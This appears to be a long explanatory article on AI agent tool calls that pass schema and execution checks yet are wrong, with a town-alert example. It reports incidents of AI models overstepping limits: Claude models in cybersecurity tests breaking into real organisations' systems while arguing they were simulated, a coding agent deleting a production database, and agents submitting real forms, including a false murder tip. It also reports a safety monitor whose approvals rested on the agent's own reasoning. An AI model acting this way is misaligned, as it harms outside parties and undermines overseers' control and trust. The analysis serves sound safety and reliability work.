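# AI agent actions that are valid but wrong, and why retries and unit tests miss them

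## What a valid but wrong action is

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it finishes the task or something stops it. It takes most of these actions through software tools. A tool can accept an action, carry it out and report success even though the action was a mistake, as when an agent deletes the live copy of a database instead of the test copy, or warns the public about a fire that was only a training exercise. These failures are hard for engineers to handle because many of the usual software defences, including retries, respond to error messages, and these failures don't produce any.

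### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so it depends on ordinary code to act. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a description and a schema, which specifies the function's arguments and their types in machine-readable form. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and fills in its arguments. The harness, which is the code around the model, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or gives its final answer. Engineers call the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results a trace.

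The model never receives the function's code. It gets the schema before the call and the result afterwards, so it can learn only what the function's author chose to return about the action's effect, often a short confirmation and a status code. Web services attach a three-digit status code to every response. A 200 means the server handled the request, and a 500 means something broke on the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools, has a similar marker, a field named `isError` that is true when the tool failed. Neither marker shows whether the request should have been sent.

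### A false alarm in Northfield

In an invented example, a town runs an agent that follows a live transcript of fire-service radio. Its one tool, `send_alert(event, area, severity)`, sends alerts to residents' phones. The schema requires a hazard from a fixed list, a district or street on the town's map, and a severity of "advisory", "warning" or "evacuate".

One afternoon the fire crews hold a training exercise at a warehouse in the district of Northfield. They announce the exercise at the start and then talk as they would at a real fire: heavy smoke, two people missing, clear the area. The agent makes this call:

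```json
{
  "name": "send_alert",
  "arguments": {
    "event": "structure_fire",
    "area": "Northfield",
    "severity": "evacuate"
  }
}
```

The alert service responds with status 200, and the harness passes this result to the agent:

```json
{
  "content": "Alert A-2207 sent to 18,412 phones in Northfield.",
  "isError": false
}
```

Everything in the result is true and the service did what the call asked, so the agent goes back to following the radio. But 18,412 people now have an order to leave their homes when there is no fire. Human operators of real warning systems have made the same mistake without any AI.

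### Three questions about one call

We can ask three questions about the Northfield call: whether it fits the schema, whether the tool can run it, and whether it is the right thing to do here. Sigdel and Baral (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. They call a schema violation "interface misuse". A call that fits the schema but fails when the tool tries to run it, for example because a file does not exist, is an "execution failure". A call that fits the schema but is unproductive or out of line with the task is "semantic misuse".

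Software can fully enforce a schema while the model is still writing. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a method called constrained decoding. After each token, or small piece of text, the software works out which next tokens would keep the output within the schema and lowers the probability of all others to zero. On OpenAI's tests of complicated schemas, a GPT-4o model with this feature matched the schema every time, while an older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* offers the same guarantee and extends it to the tool's name. A booking function that needs a whole number of passengers will therefore always receive 2 rather than "two". But 2 may be the wrong number, and OpenAI warned at the launch that the model "may still make mistakes within the values".

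Whether a call can run also depends on the tool's own state, so the tool has to check. In the Model Context Protocol's example, a flight search for a past date returns `isError` set to true and a message that the departure date must be in the future.

Whether a call *c* fits the schema depends on *c* alone, and whether it runs depends on *c* and the state of the tool, *s*. Whether it is right depends on *c*, the user's intent *u* and the state of the world *w*, and the call contains neither *u* nor *w*. If the same warehouse really burned on another day, the agent could send the same *c* as in the exercise to a tool in the same state *s*, for a user who still wants to warn people about fires. Only *w* would differ between the two days, and so would the correct verdict. A check that reads only *c* and *s* must return the same answer on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them.

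It would help to move a fact out of *w* and into *s*. If `send_alert` looked up the fire service's calendar of exercises, it could refuse the Northfield call with an error, just as the flight tool refuses a past date. Adding a required fourth argument, `mode`, with the values "live" and "exercise" would not help, because an agent that had taken the exercise for a fire would fill in "live". Whether a wrong call can run therefore depends on what the tool's author made it check.

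A well-formed wrong action fits the schema and runs without an error, but is not what the situation required. The Northfield call is an example. Often the agent lacks the operating context, meaning the facts that determine what an action means, such as whether it is part of an exercise or live, or in staging or production.

Some evidence suggests that these errors outnumber mechanical ones. *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates tool-use scenarios from tool specifications, graded the arguments in its calls and sorted the faulty records by their worst fault. Wrong values accounted for 223 records, against 35 for format, 31 for type and 11 for argument names. Sigdel and Baral compared tool descriptions in prose with formal schemas containing the same information. The schemas cut the average number of invalid calls from 5.39 to 3.72, but semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Part of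 that rise may come from how errors were counted, since a call that fails the schema can't also count as semantic misuse. The pilot was also very small, and its only model, which had half a billion parameters, completed none of its tasks. Still, the result is consistent with the argument above that a schema can't catch errors that lie outside the call.

### Failures that look similar

Dependable computing had terms for such failures long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the field's main definitions. Laprie distinguishes signalled failures, which come with a warning that the service has gone wrong, from unsignalled ones, which do not. He also distinguishes a system that does not comply with its specification from a specification that does not adequately describe what the system is for. The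 Northfield alert is an unsignalled failure with an inadequate specification. `send_alert` complied with its specification, but the three typed fields in that specification do not describe what a public warning is for.

Malformed calls and calls to nonexistent tools produce errors. The harness would have received one if the agent had left out the area or called a `send_siren` function that nobody had built. Models handle these errors fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries an invalid request two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. In the *ToolMATH* (2026) benchmark, people labelled failed traces, with separate labels for a nonexistent tool, a breach of the schema, and a call with valid argument types but wrong values. Even the label for wrong values does not quite fit Northfield, because the event, district and severity all match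 what the crews said on the radio, but the agent should not have made the call at all.

An agent can also claim a result without making a call, for instance by writing "Northfield alerted" in its log. *ToolFailBench* (2026) labels the absence of a valid executed call "tool-skip", and uses "output-fabrication" for an agent that makes the call but adds invented details to what it returned. These cases may not raise an error either, but comparing the agent's claims with the trace will expose them. If the agent did send the Northfield alert, its claim matches the trace, so this comparison won't show whether the alert was the right action.

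A valid but wrong action is most easily confused with a silent fault, in which a tool fails to carry out a call but still returns a success status. For example, if the warehouse really is burning and the agent sends the correct alert, the alert service might return 200 but deliver nothing. The agent's action is right, and the fault is in the tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examined 15 public research APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a service) and found at least one silent fault in 11 of them. In a typical fault, the API ignores a misnamed filter and returns a record count that is far too high. *SilentProbe* (Li, 2026) describes a related problem in which a query that matched nothing and a query that the server could not interpret can both return 200 with a readable body, with no field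 that lets the agent tell them apart.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses a wider definition, which requires that the call appears to succeed, that the returned information is insufficient for the task, and that nobody tells the agent or user downstream about the shortfall. In the paper's example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then reports on "the records". In the paper's tests, the agent generally disclosed loud failures, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to disclose silent ones.

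The distinction matters in practice because engineers can look for a silent fault in the tool itself. They can test the tool against an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever it has worked correctly, such as a filtered list containing only records that match the filter. `send_alert` would pass every test of that kind. A silent fault can also lead to a well-formed wrong action. An agent that receives a silently wrong count may take a next step that is sensible given the count but wrong given the facts. The fault can also be in the harness. Red Hat, a software company, describes harness code that expects the label "arguments", receives "parameters" instead, and passes the tool an empty or wrong set of values without reporting an error, so the tool runs on input the model didn't specify.

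Deliberate misbehaviour is a separate problem. An agent could recognise the exercise and send the alert anyway, in pursuit of some other goal. Its call and the response could match the ones above character for character, and only what led to the call would differ. That difference affects the remedy, because a reliable feed of exercise announcements would help the mistaken agent but wouldn't stop one that already knew about the exercise.

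### What "confidently" means

People often say that an agent did the wrong thing confidently, meaning that it acted without hedging or asking anyone. This differs from the confidence a model states when asked for a number, which researchers measure separately. A tool call leaves little room to express doubt. `send_alert` has no field for "this may be a drill", so an agent that puts the chance of a real fire at 60% sends residents the same message as one that puts it at 99%. To act on its doubt, an agent must do something else, such as ask the duty officer, or abstain, which means giving no answer or taking no action because it cannot confirm the result.

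### Two hard cases

Suppose the warehouse is on fire and the duty officer tells the agent to "alert people near the warehouse". The officer means the two streets beside the building, but the agent alerts all of Northfield. Both readings are defensible, and the agent's action follows one of them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, contrasts two ways of classifying such a case. The ToolScan taxonomy classifies what went wrong in the agent's output, while NoisyToolBench classifies what the instruction left unspecified, a defect that was present before the agent acted.

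An action can be wrong even when the instruction's wording permits it, but not every mismatch with an unspoken intention should count as wrong. The stakes seem the best guide. If either reading would do little harm, choosing one is acceptable even when the user turns out to have meant the other. If one reading empties a district, the agent's mistake was to act without asking which was meant. A grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a run was correct) will overcount failures if it accepts only one answer to an instruction with two. Sigdel and Baral guard against this by listing several acceptable sequences of calls for each task.

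The other hard case is a right action taken for a wrong reason. The agent mistakes the exercise for a real fire and orders Northfield to evacuate, but a gas main under the same warehouse happens to have just set the building on fire, so the residents needed the alert. The definition concerns whether the action fits the situation, so this is not a well-formed wrong action, and a test that looked only at the outcome would pass it. The agent will still make the same mistake at the next exercise. A test like Sigdel and Baral's, which checks whether each call was acceptable given the evidence so far, could fail this run.

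Calling an action valid but wrong does not mean the agent was at fault. If the crews had never announced the exercise, the agent might have had every reason to believe the fire was real, and the alert would still have been wrong.

### The oracle

All of these verdicts depend on knowing what the right action would have been. Software testers call the source of that knowledge an oracle. The schema is the oracle for schema fit, so software can check it easily. The tool is the oracle for whether a call can run, and a silent fault is a case where that oracle is unreliable. Nothing in the loop is an oracle for whether a call is right, so somebody has to supply that information from outside.

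Recognizing a wrong alert is easy in a test, because the test's author stages the drill and knows in advance that the correct number of alerts is zero. An agent on duty doesn't have that information. It could check the exercise calendar, but a drill arranged that morning won't be listed. It could also ask the dispatcher, who will usually know but may take two minutes to answer, and that delay matters if the fire is real.

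## Taking an exercise for a live event, and the reverse

Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* reports a real case much like the invented Northfield alert. On 30 January 2026, firefighters in Frederick, Colorado, were simulating a downtown structure fire for training. An AI alert app picked up their radio traffic and notified some residents that crews were battling a "commercial blaze". A screenshot posted on Facebook caused concern until a commenter wrote from an office in the building that nothing was going on there. The Frederick-Firestone Fire Protection District explained in a post that the app had misinterpreted the exercise.

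The district's spokesperson, Summer Campos, could not confirm which app sent the notification and wasn't sure how it had access to the crews' channel. CrimeRadar, an app that uses AI to summarise public dispatch audio, did carry a post about a fire in downtown Frederick, but that doesn't prove it sent the notification. Firehouse's account also leaves open whether the crews announced the exercise on the air. The software may have dropped an announcement that was in the audio, but if the crews made none, even a perfect transcript would have read like a real fire. The district will now use a tactical channel that doesn't air publicly, which addresses both possibilities, though the app can still pick up exercises elsewhere.

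As in Northfield, the error in the Frederick alert was about operating context. The alert could match everything the crews said and still be false, unlike one based on misheard radio traffic.

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a live event as an exercise. It may then ignore a real emergency, or do things to real people and systems that it would otherwise have avoided. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. For example, an alerting agent that requires strong proof that an event is live will send fewer false alarms but miss more fires. A test therefore has to pair each exercise with a matching live event to show whether the agent can tell them apart.

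### Real companies taken for part of a test

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases of the opposite error. Claude models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. When the models' searches led to real organisations, the models treated those organisations as part of the exercise and gained access to their systems.

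Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six runs had ended in unauthorised access, four of them to the same organisation. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

The exercise label was missing or lost in Frederick, whereas Anthropic's models had one that was false. Realistic surroundings were weak evidence that the label was wrong, because designers of such tests add realistic detail on purpose. A convincing company website is about as consistent with a good simulation as with the real internet.

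The models did come across stronger signs, and they responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, as its written reasoning shows. In two of them it argued that the real company must belong to the exercise. It did not stop in any of them on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then argued its way back to the simulation, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. The clock was right, and the model's actions went on to affect 15 outside systems.
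- An internal research model treated the machines it reached as simulated for most of its run. Later it recognised that one belonged to a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. No other model in the July account did so.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the test, but a misconfiguration in the harness kept the abort command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times. Meanwhile it moved on to an outside system, which it described as part of the exercise.

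The July search had missed the transcripts that contained this case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. Seven runs is a tiny fraction of that total, but the fraction doesn't measure how often a model errs when it encounters a live system, because most transcripts give it no chance to.

### Whether "mistake" fits

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, reasoning that the models had a false belief about where they were. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote about themselves. It now also faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could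 cause harm.

If an agent acts wrongly only because it misjudges its context, better evidence about that context should change what it does. Anthropic tested this by restarting each model from a chosen point in its trace, editing the evidence it saw, and counting how often it went ahead with the action.

The research model's behaviour comes closest to an honest mistake. It backed off in every replay where Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and in none where Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one. With the original evidence, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its stop in July, which looked reassuring, may have been luck. Anthropic also restarted the model near the point where its original target had gone offline, with an added instruction that let it end a broken test without penalty. The model gave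 up within four turns every time.

Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission to act against it. Adding a record showing that the company had been in business for years therefore barely changed how often the model did so (69% of replays before, 67% after). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had assumed that anything with the right name that it could reach from the exercise network was a permitted target, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays. A human tester who did the same would have been negligent as well as mistaken.

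"Mistake" describes Mythos 5's behavior least well, because doubt about whether the internet was simulated did not by itself stop the model from acting. Adding signs of a real internet at the point where it committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. Its belief about the context did have some effect, since an explicit line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan. In 22% of those replays, though, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

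Anthropic also showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run. Anthropic interprets the gap as bias. Part of the gap may instead be because the model trusted a prompt that falsely ruled out internet access, while the copies saw neither that prompt nor the rest of the context. The replays are better evidence of bias, because the model kept its context and still went ahead while conceding that the target might be real.

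A low estimate of the probability that the target is real would not excuse continuing. Let *p* be that probability, *H* the harm of continuing if the target is real, and *B* the benefit of finishing the exercise if it isn't. Continuing makes sense only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, so *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the limit is about 0.1%. In one replay, Mythos 5's estimate was 5%, and it fell to 1 to 2% or less when Anthropic asked why the model was proceeding. Even 1% is ten times the limit under these assumptions.

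Training may push models towards this error. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one when unsure. That conclusion is usually correct in training, but a released agent with the same habit will sometimes mistake a live system for a simulation.

These cases make it harder to distinguish an agent that is mistaken from one that knows better. An accurate statement of what is live and what is in scope would probably have stopped the research model and Opus 4.7. An agent that goes ahead while unsure also needs a rule to treat anything that might be live as live.

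### Live forms and databases

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further, less dramatic cases of the error from its tests. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, one of these pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, and submitted it. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

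The instructions barred logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* relays Anthropic's interpretation that Claude seemed to be creating example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. On this reading, Claude submitted a practice tip through a real form. The interpretation is plausible because Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank, although Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis.

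Search Engine Journal describes two more cases from the same report. An unreleased research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it misjudged which stage it had reached and expected one more confirmation page.

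Software companies keep a similar division between staging, a copy of their systems for trying things out, and production, which customers use. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is a first-hand account of an agent crossing that division, by the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's infrastructure provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the production database and the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

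The delete call contained one argument, an alphanumeric identifier that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. Railway's service carried out the call without asking for confirmation. When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

That answer is weaker evidence than it looks. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised treating the details skeptically because the chatbot supplied some of them. An agent's explanation also depends partly on how someone asks for it. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that the answer was private.

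Crane's account establishes that the agent was working in staging and that the volume held production data. Confusing the two was only part of the problem, because nobody had asked the agent to delete a staging volume either. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered, which Crane did not know when he wrote.

### The same error in people and older machines

In a closely related slip, which human-factors researchers call a mode error, a person takes an action that would be right in one mode of a device while the device is in another. In the text editor vi, pressing the D key twice deletes a line in command mode and types two letters in insert mode. Someone who loses a line this way pressed the keys they meant to press. The psychologist Donald Norman attributed such slips to people misclassifying the situation. Designers can make the current mode hard to overlook, or give an action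 with serious effects a different command in each mode.

PocketOS fits this description well. Railway's delete command took the same form whichever environment the volume belonged to, so it didn't show the mode. An agent also has fewer clues to the mode than a person at a keyboard, who can look around the room or remember what a colleague said that morning. The agent has only its training and the text the harness passes to it.

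Exercises have triggered real warnings for decades. *False Alarm Siren in Ohio Offers Reminder for Police Trainers* (Wyllie, 2022) reports that a training exercise in Kettering, Ohio, accidentally set off a real tornado siren for about five minutes in December 2021. A far more dangerous case occurred on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Data for a simulated Soviet attack got into the live warning computer, and the screens showed a large missile launch. The computer displayed the data correctly but had no indication that the missiles were part of a test, and American forces began to prepare for a real attack before officers established that there was none.

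### How the exercise label gets lost

On 21 August 2025 the University of California, Davis, sent a warning of an active shooter as part of a police and fire exercise. UC Davis' *WarnMe Message Sent in Error* explains that the university meant the warning for a limited group of emergency staff, but other people apparently received it through an alerting service called Nixle. The text message did not include the word "drill", although a linked message did.

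CBS News' *UC Davis active shooter alert was sent in error, school says* reports that about 8,000 people received the text, which told them to evacuate or to "seek shelter and barricade". The correct label already existed, and the people who needed it could reach it with one tap. The university sent a correction 17 minutes later, according to the times in Basada's *UC Davis active shooter warning sent to students*.

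Labels like this are easy to lose because people tend to give them once, at the start, and expect them to cover everything that follows. Suppose software cuts the Northfield radio traffic into two-minute pieces and summarises each one. The first piece contains the announcement of the exercise. The fifth contains reports of heavy smoke and two missing people, and a faithful summary reads like a report of a fire. If the alerting agent receives only that summary, it will produce a false alert even though every earlier step worked as designed.

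Short formats make the loss more likely. A phone notification has room for what happened and where, so qualifications tend to end up on the page it opens. CrimeRadar tells readers to verify its summaries with official sources, in a disclaimer that Firehouse reports users see when they click into an alert for more detail. The disclaimer is standard, so readers can't use it to tell an alert based on a drill from one based on a fire.

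Other parts of the operating context, such as location, can go missing in the same way. In December 2025, CrimeRadar told users that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri. Police there said the app had transcribed dispatch traffic from other jurisdictions, according to KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025).

Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) condensed the original Frederick story. It kept Campos's uncertainty about how the app got access to the channel, but omitted that she couldn't confirm which app it was. It discusses CrimeRadar immediately afterward, so a reader could easily conclude that CrimeRadar sent the Frederick notification. A language model given only the shorter article would have no way to recover the omitted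 fact.

An agent can lose track of whether an event is live or an exercise partway through a run. In a long run, the harness periodically condenses the earlier part of the trace into a summary so that the model can continue within its length limit, a process called compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 trace at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model settled on its plan, and had fallen to between 5% and 25% well before the first compaction. It dropped to nearly zero after that compaction and jumped back to about 40% after the second. The shifts after each compaction suggest that the summaries changed how the model understood its situation, though one trace can't show which omissions mattered.

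Even a label that stays in the trace has less effect as the run continues. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

It is better to attach the label to every message as a separate field, which each system must copy unchanged. The organiser of the exercise has to set it, because the agent would only enter what it already believes. Separate credentials for exercises can back up the label. Neither measure helps if whoever sets the label is wrong, as Anthropic was when it told its models that they had no internet access.

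### Why repeated reports may not confirm anything

An agent that doubts a report can look for a second one, but both may come from the same source. Firehouse reports that in autumn 2025 the neighbourhood app Nextdoor sent an alert about an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder, Colorado. A screenshot reached Reddit, several worried people called the dispatch centre, and police scrambled to find accurate information. There was no shooter. The AI service behind the alert had taken the information from an old online post. An agent could have counted the alert, the Reddit discussion and the emergency calls as separate reports, although all of them came from that post.

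The error is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Let *F* stand for a real fire and *D* for a drill, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be two reports of a fire. Once the agent has *R*₁, the second report changes the odds of a real fire by this factor:

P(*R*₂ | *F*, *R*₁) / P(*R*₂ | *D*, *R*₁)

If *R*₂ merely copies *R*₁, it is equally likely to appear in either case. The factor is 1, and the report adds nothing.

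Suppose that in Northfield the odds of a real fire start at 1 to 20, and that each independent report is ten times as likely in a fire as in a drill. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 1,000, to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. If two of the reports are copies of the third, the odds rise only tenfold, to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent reports will order an evacuation when a drill is still more likely.

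The officers on duty in 1979 faced this problem. Screens at several American command posts showed the same attack because the same computer system supplied them all. The officers checked the satellites and radar stations that would have detected real missiles, and these showed no attack.

Software that checks an agent can make the same mistake. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the trace of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed, which suggests that its earlier approval rested largely on the agent's own account.

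OpenAI disclosed a similar case from a test run with Irregular, where a fictional target's name matched a real domain. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single underlying issue. The disclosures show that models from two companies can mistake a live system for an exercise, but they are poor evidence of how often test environments fail.

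A second source is useful if it would have reported something different had the first been wrong. In Frederick, the best second source was the person in the building, who would have known whether it was on fire.

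## How a valid call comes to be wrong

In most of the exercise mix-ups, the agent misunderstood its situation before it wrote a call, but a request's meaning can also change later. The agent reads its input, chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. An adapter, the code that translates calls into commands for a particular system, passes the call on. The tool runs, and the agent reads the result. Any of these stages can produce output that is valid in form but no longer matches what the user meant.

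### Reading the input

On 10 April 2026, CrimeRadar posted a false alert about a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary School in Missouri. DeLay (2026), in *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School*, relays the company's explanation to the county sheriff's office that its system had transcribed "show me out at", which officers use to tell a dispatcher where they have stopped, as "shooting at". A shooting is a real type of incident and the school is a real place, so the transcript passed to later stages contained no sign of the error, and an alert based on it would match it.

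News 5 Cleveland's *CrimeRadar admits report of shots fired at Streetsboro elementary school* describes an earlier error. On 9 December 2025, a kindergarten pupil in Streetsboro, Ohio, pulled a fire alarm. CrimeRadar's system mistook "fire alarm" for "firearm" in one of two emergency calls and posted a report of gunfire at the school. It also posted a correct report of a fire alarm there. The conflict between the posts was a reason to doubt the gunfire report, but the system deleted that report only after a user flagged it the next day.

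The company announced better audio processing after each error. Cowboy State Daily's *AI Dispatch App Reports Man Killed At Gillette Apartments* (2026) says that in November 2026 CrimeRadar reported a possible homicide in Gillette, Wyoming, where deputies had arrested a woman on a warrant. A sheriff's lieutenant couldn't tell what the software might have mistranscribed, so the error may have arisen in the summary and not in the transcript. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reports that another app, Citizen, also made this kind of mistake when it turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident".

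### Choosing the tool

An agent can understand a request and still use the wrong tool for it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, describes an agent that had to update an incident record. It searched with an identifier in the wrong format, found nothing, and created a new incident instead. The call was valid and succeeded, but the original record stayed unchanged.

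The agent may also pick a tool that can complete the task but that the user would have ruled out. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 tasks with five models and four harnesses, removing different parts of the instructions. When the instructions left out the restrictions on what the agent could access or do, it completed the task in 77.5% of runs, about as many as with full instructions. Only 4.7% of runs complied with the restrictions, compared with 98.7% when the instructions stated them.

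The low figure shows that the agents seldom asked about the missing rules, not that they disobeyed them, since they had never seen them. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%, which implies that they asked in about one run in twenty. When the goal itself was missing, they estimated that full answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%. An agent notices a missing goal because it can't proceed without one, but it can proceed without knowing about a prohibition. The rate of asking also depended on the harness. When instructions were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

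### Filling in the arguments

*Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) argues that research on tool use has concentrated on when to call a tool, which one to call and in what order, and has left the argument values to the model. The model may, for example, supply a real identifier that belongs to the wrong record.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop. Its `find_user_id_by_name_zip` tool returns only the first customer who matches a name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code and placed that customer first in the database. In one conversation the tool returned `yara_muller_5139`, the other customer's identifier. The agent told the user "I found your account, Yara" and cancelled an order on that other customer's account.

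Thirteen agents changed the wrong account in 23% of 1,131 conversations, mostly without questioning whose it was. Two newer models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. The mistake depended on the order of two database records. The thirteen agents never made it when the right customer's record came first.

Because the researchers planted the duplicate, these figures don't estimate how often deployed agents make this error. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five give no sign that more records exist. Nearly all of those can return at least ten records, though, so two customers with the same name would both appear.

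An agent can also guess a value that the user didn't give. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The agent assumes Apple and adds its symbol, AAPL. When the user then specifies Zeta Corp, the agent adds ZETA but leaves AAPL on the list.

Some models guess even when they could leave a field blank. Li gave models a search tool with twenty parameters for tasks that needed three. In every call, two models filled in a value they couldn't know, such as the cursor that marks a position in a list of results, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, although the schema didn't mention wildcards. When the tool offered only the three relevant parameters, the average number filled in per call fell from 5.4 to 3.0.

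### Translating the call

autoMate is an open-source program that lets an agent operate a computer's graphical interface. When the agent asks to scroll 200 pixels, the program's adapter replaces that number with a system value of 500, and the page scrolls past the target. The agent's call was correct when it left the model.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in a study of 40 such applications. The researchers confirmed 99 defects from GitHub reports, then looked for the same mistakes in the other applications and ended with 335 confirmed failures. Of these, 82 (24.5%) were execution defects, which occur while the software is turning the model's chosen action into an operation.

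Only some of those defects change a call's meaning. Others produce calls that the software can't parse, or send actions before the target is ready. Errors in the meaning of parameters, such as autoMate's, accounted for 17 failures in ten applications, or 5% of the total. Across all stages, 119 failures produced wrong behaviour without a signal that stopped the program. Since the researchers searched every application for each known mistake, these totals measure how widespread the coding mistakes are, not how often an agent's run goes wrong.

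Engineers can look for adapter faults without running an agent, because an adapter is ordinary code. Shao and colleagues built a program that searches source code for missing safeguards. It found every parameter-meaning defect they knew of in 20 further applications, but 43% of its reports across all defect types were false alarms.

### Running the tool

A tool can also receive the right command and apply it to the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues describe a desktop agent that typed a WhatsApp message and clicked where it saw the send button. The agent's own transparent status window covered that spot and received the click, so the message never went out.

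Web services have less visible ways to misapply a command. In the SilentProbe study, Li made four calls to a commercial people-search service, changing only the spelling and format of two filters. All four returned status 200 with no error:

| Call | Company size (`employees_range`) | Job level (`seniority`) | People found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
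| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | no filter | `vp` | 160,884 |

The service uses a comma in ranges, so call 1 searches for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and finds 28,417. Call 2 uses a term the service doesn't recognize. The schema allows any text in that field, so the call is accepted but matches nothing. An agent could easily conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

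Call 3, which writes the range with a hyphen, returns 160,884 results, exactly as many as call 4, which has no size filter. The service must have discarded the range in call 3, because call 1 rules out the other explanation, that every vice president in the database works at a company of that size. If 28,417 is the correct count, then 132,467 of the people in call 3's results, or 82%, work at companies of the wrong size. Those results still look like a good answer, so an agent is less likely to question them than an empty result.

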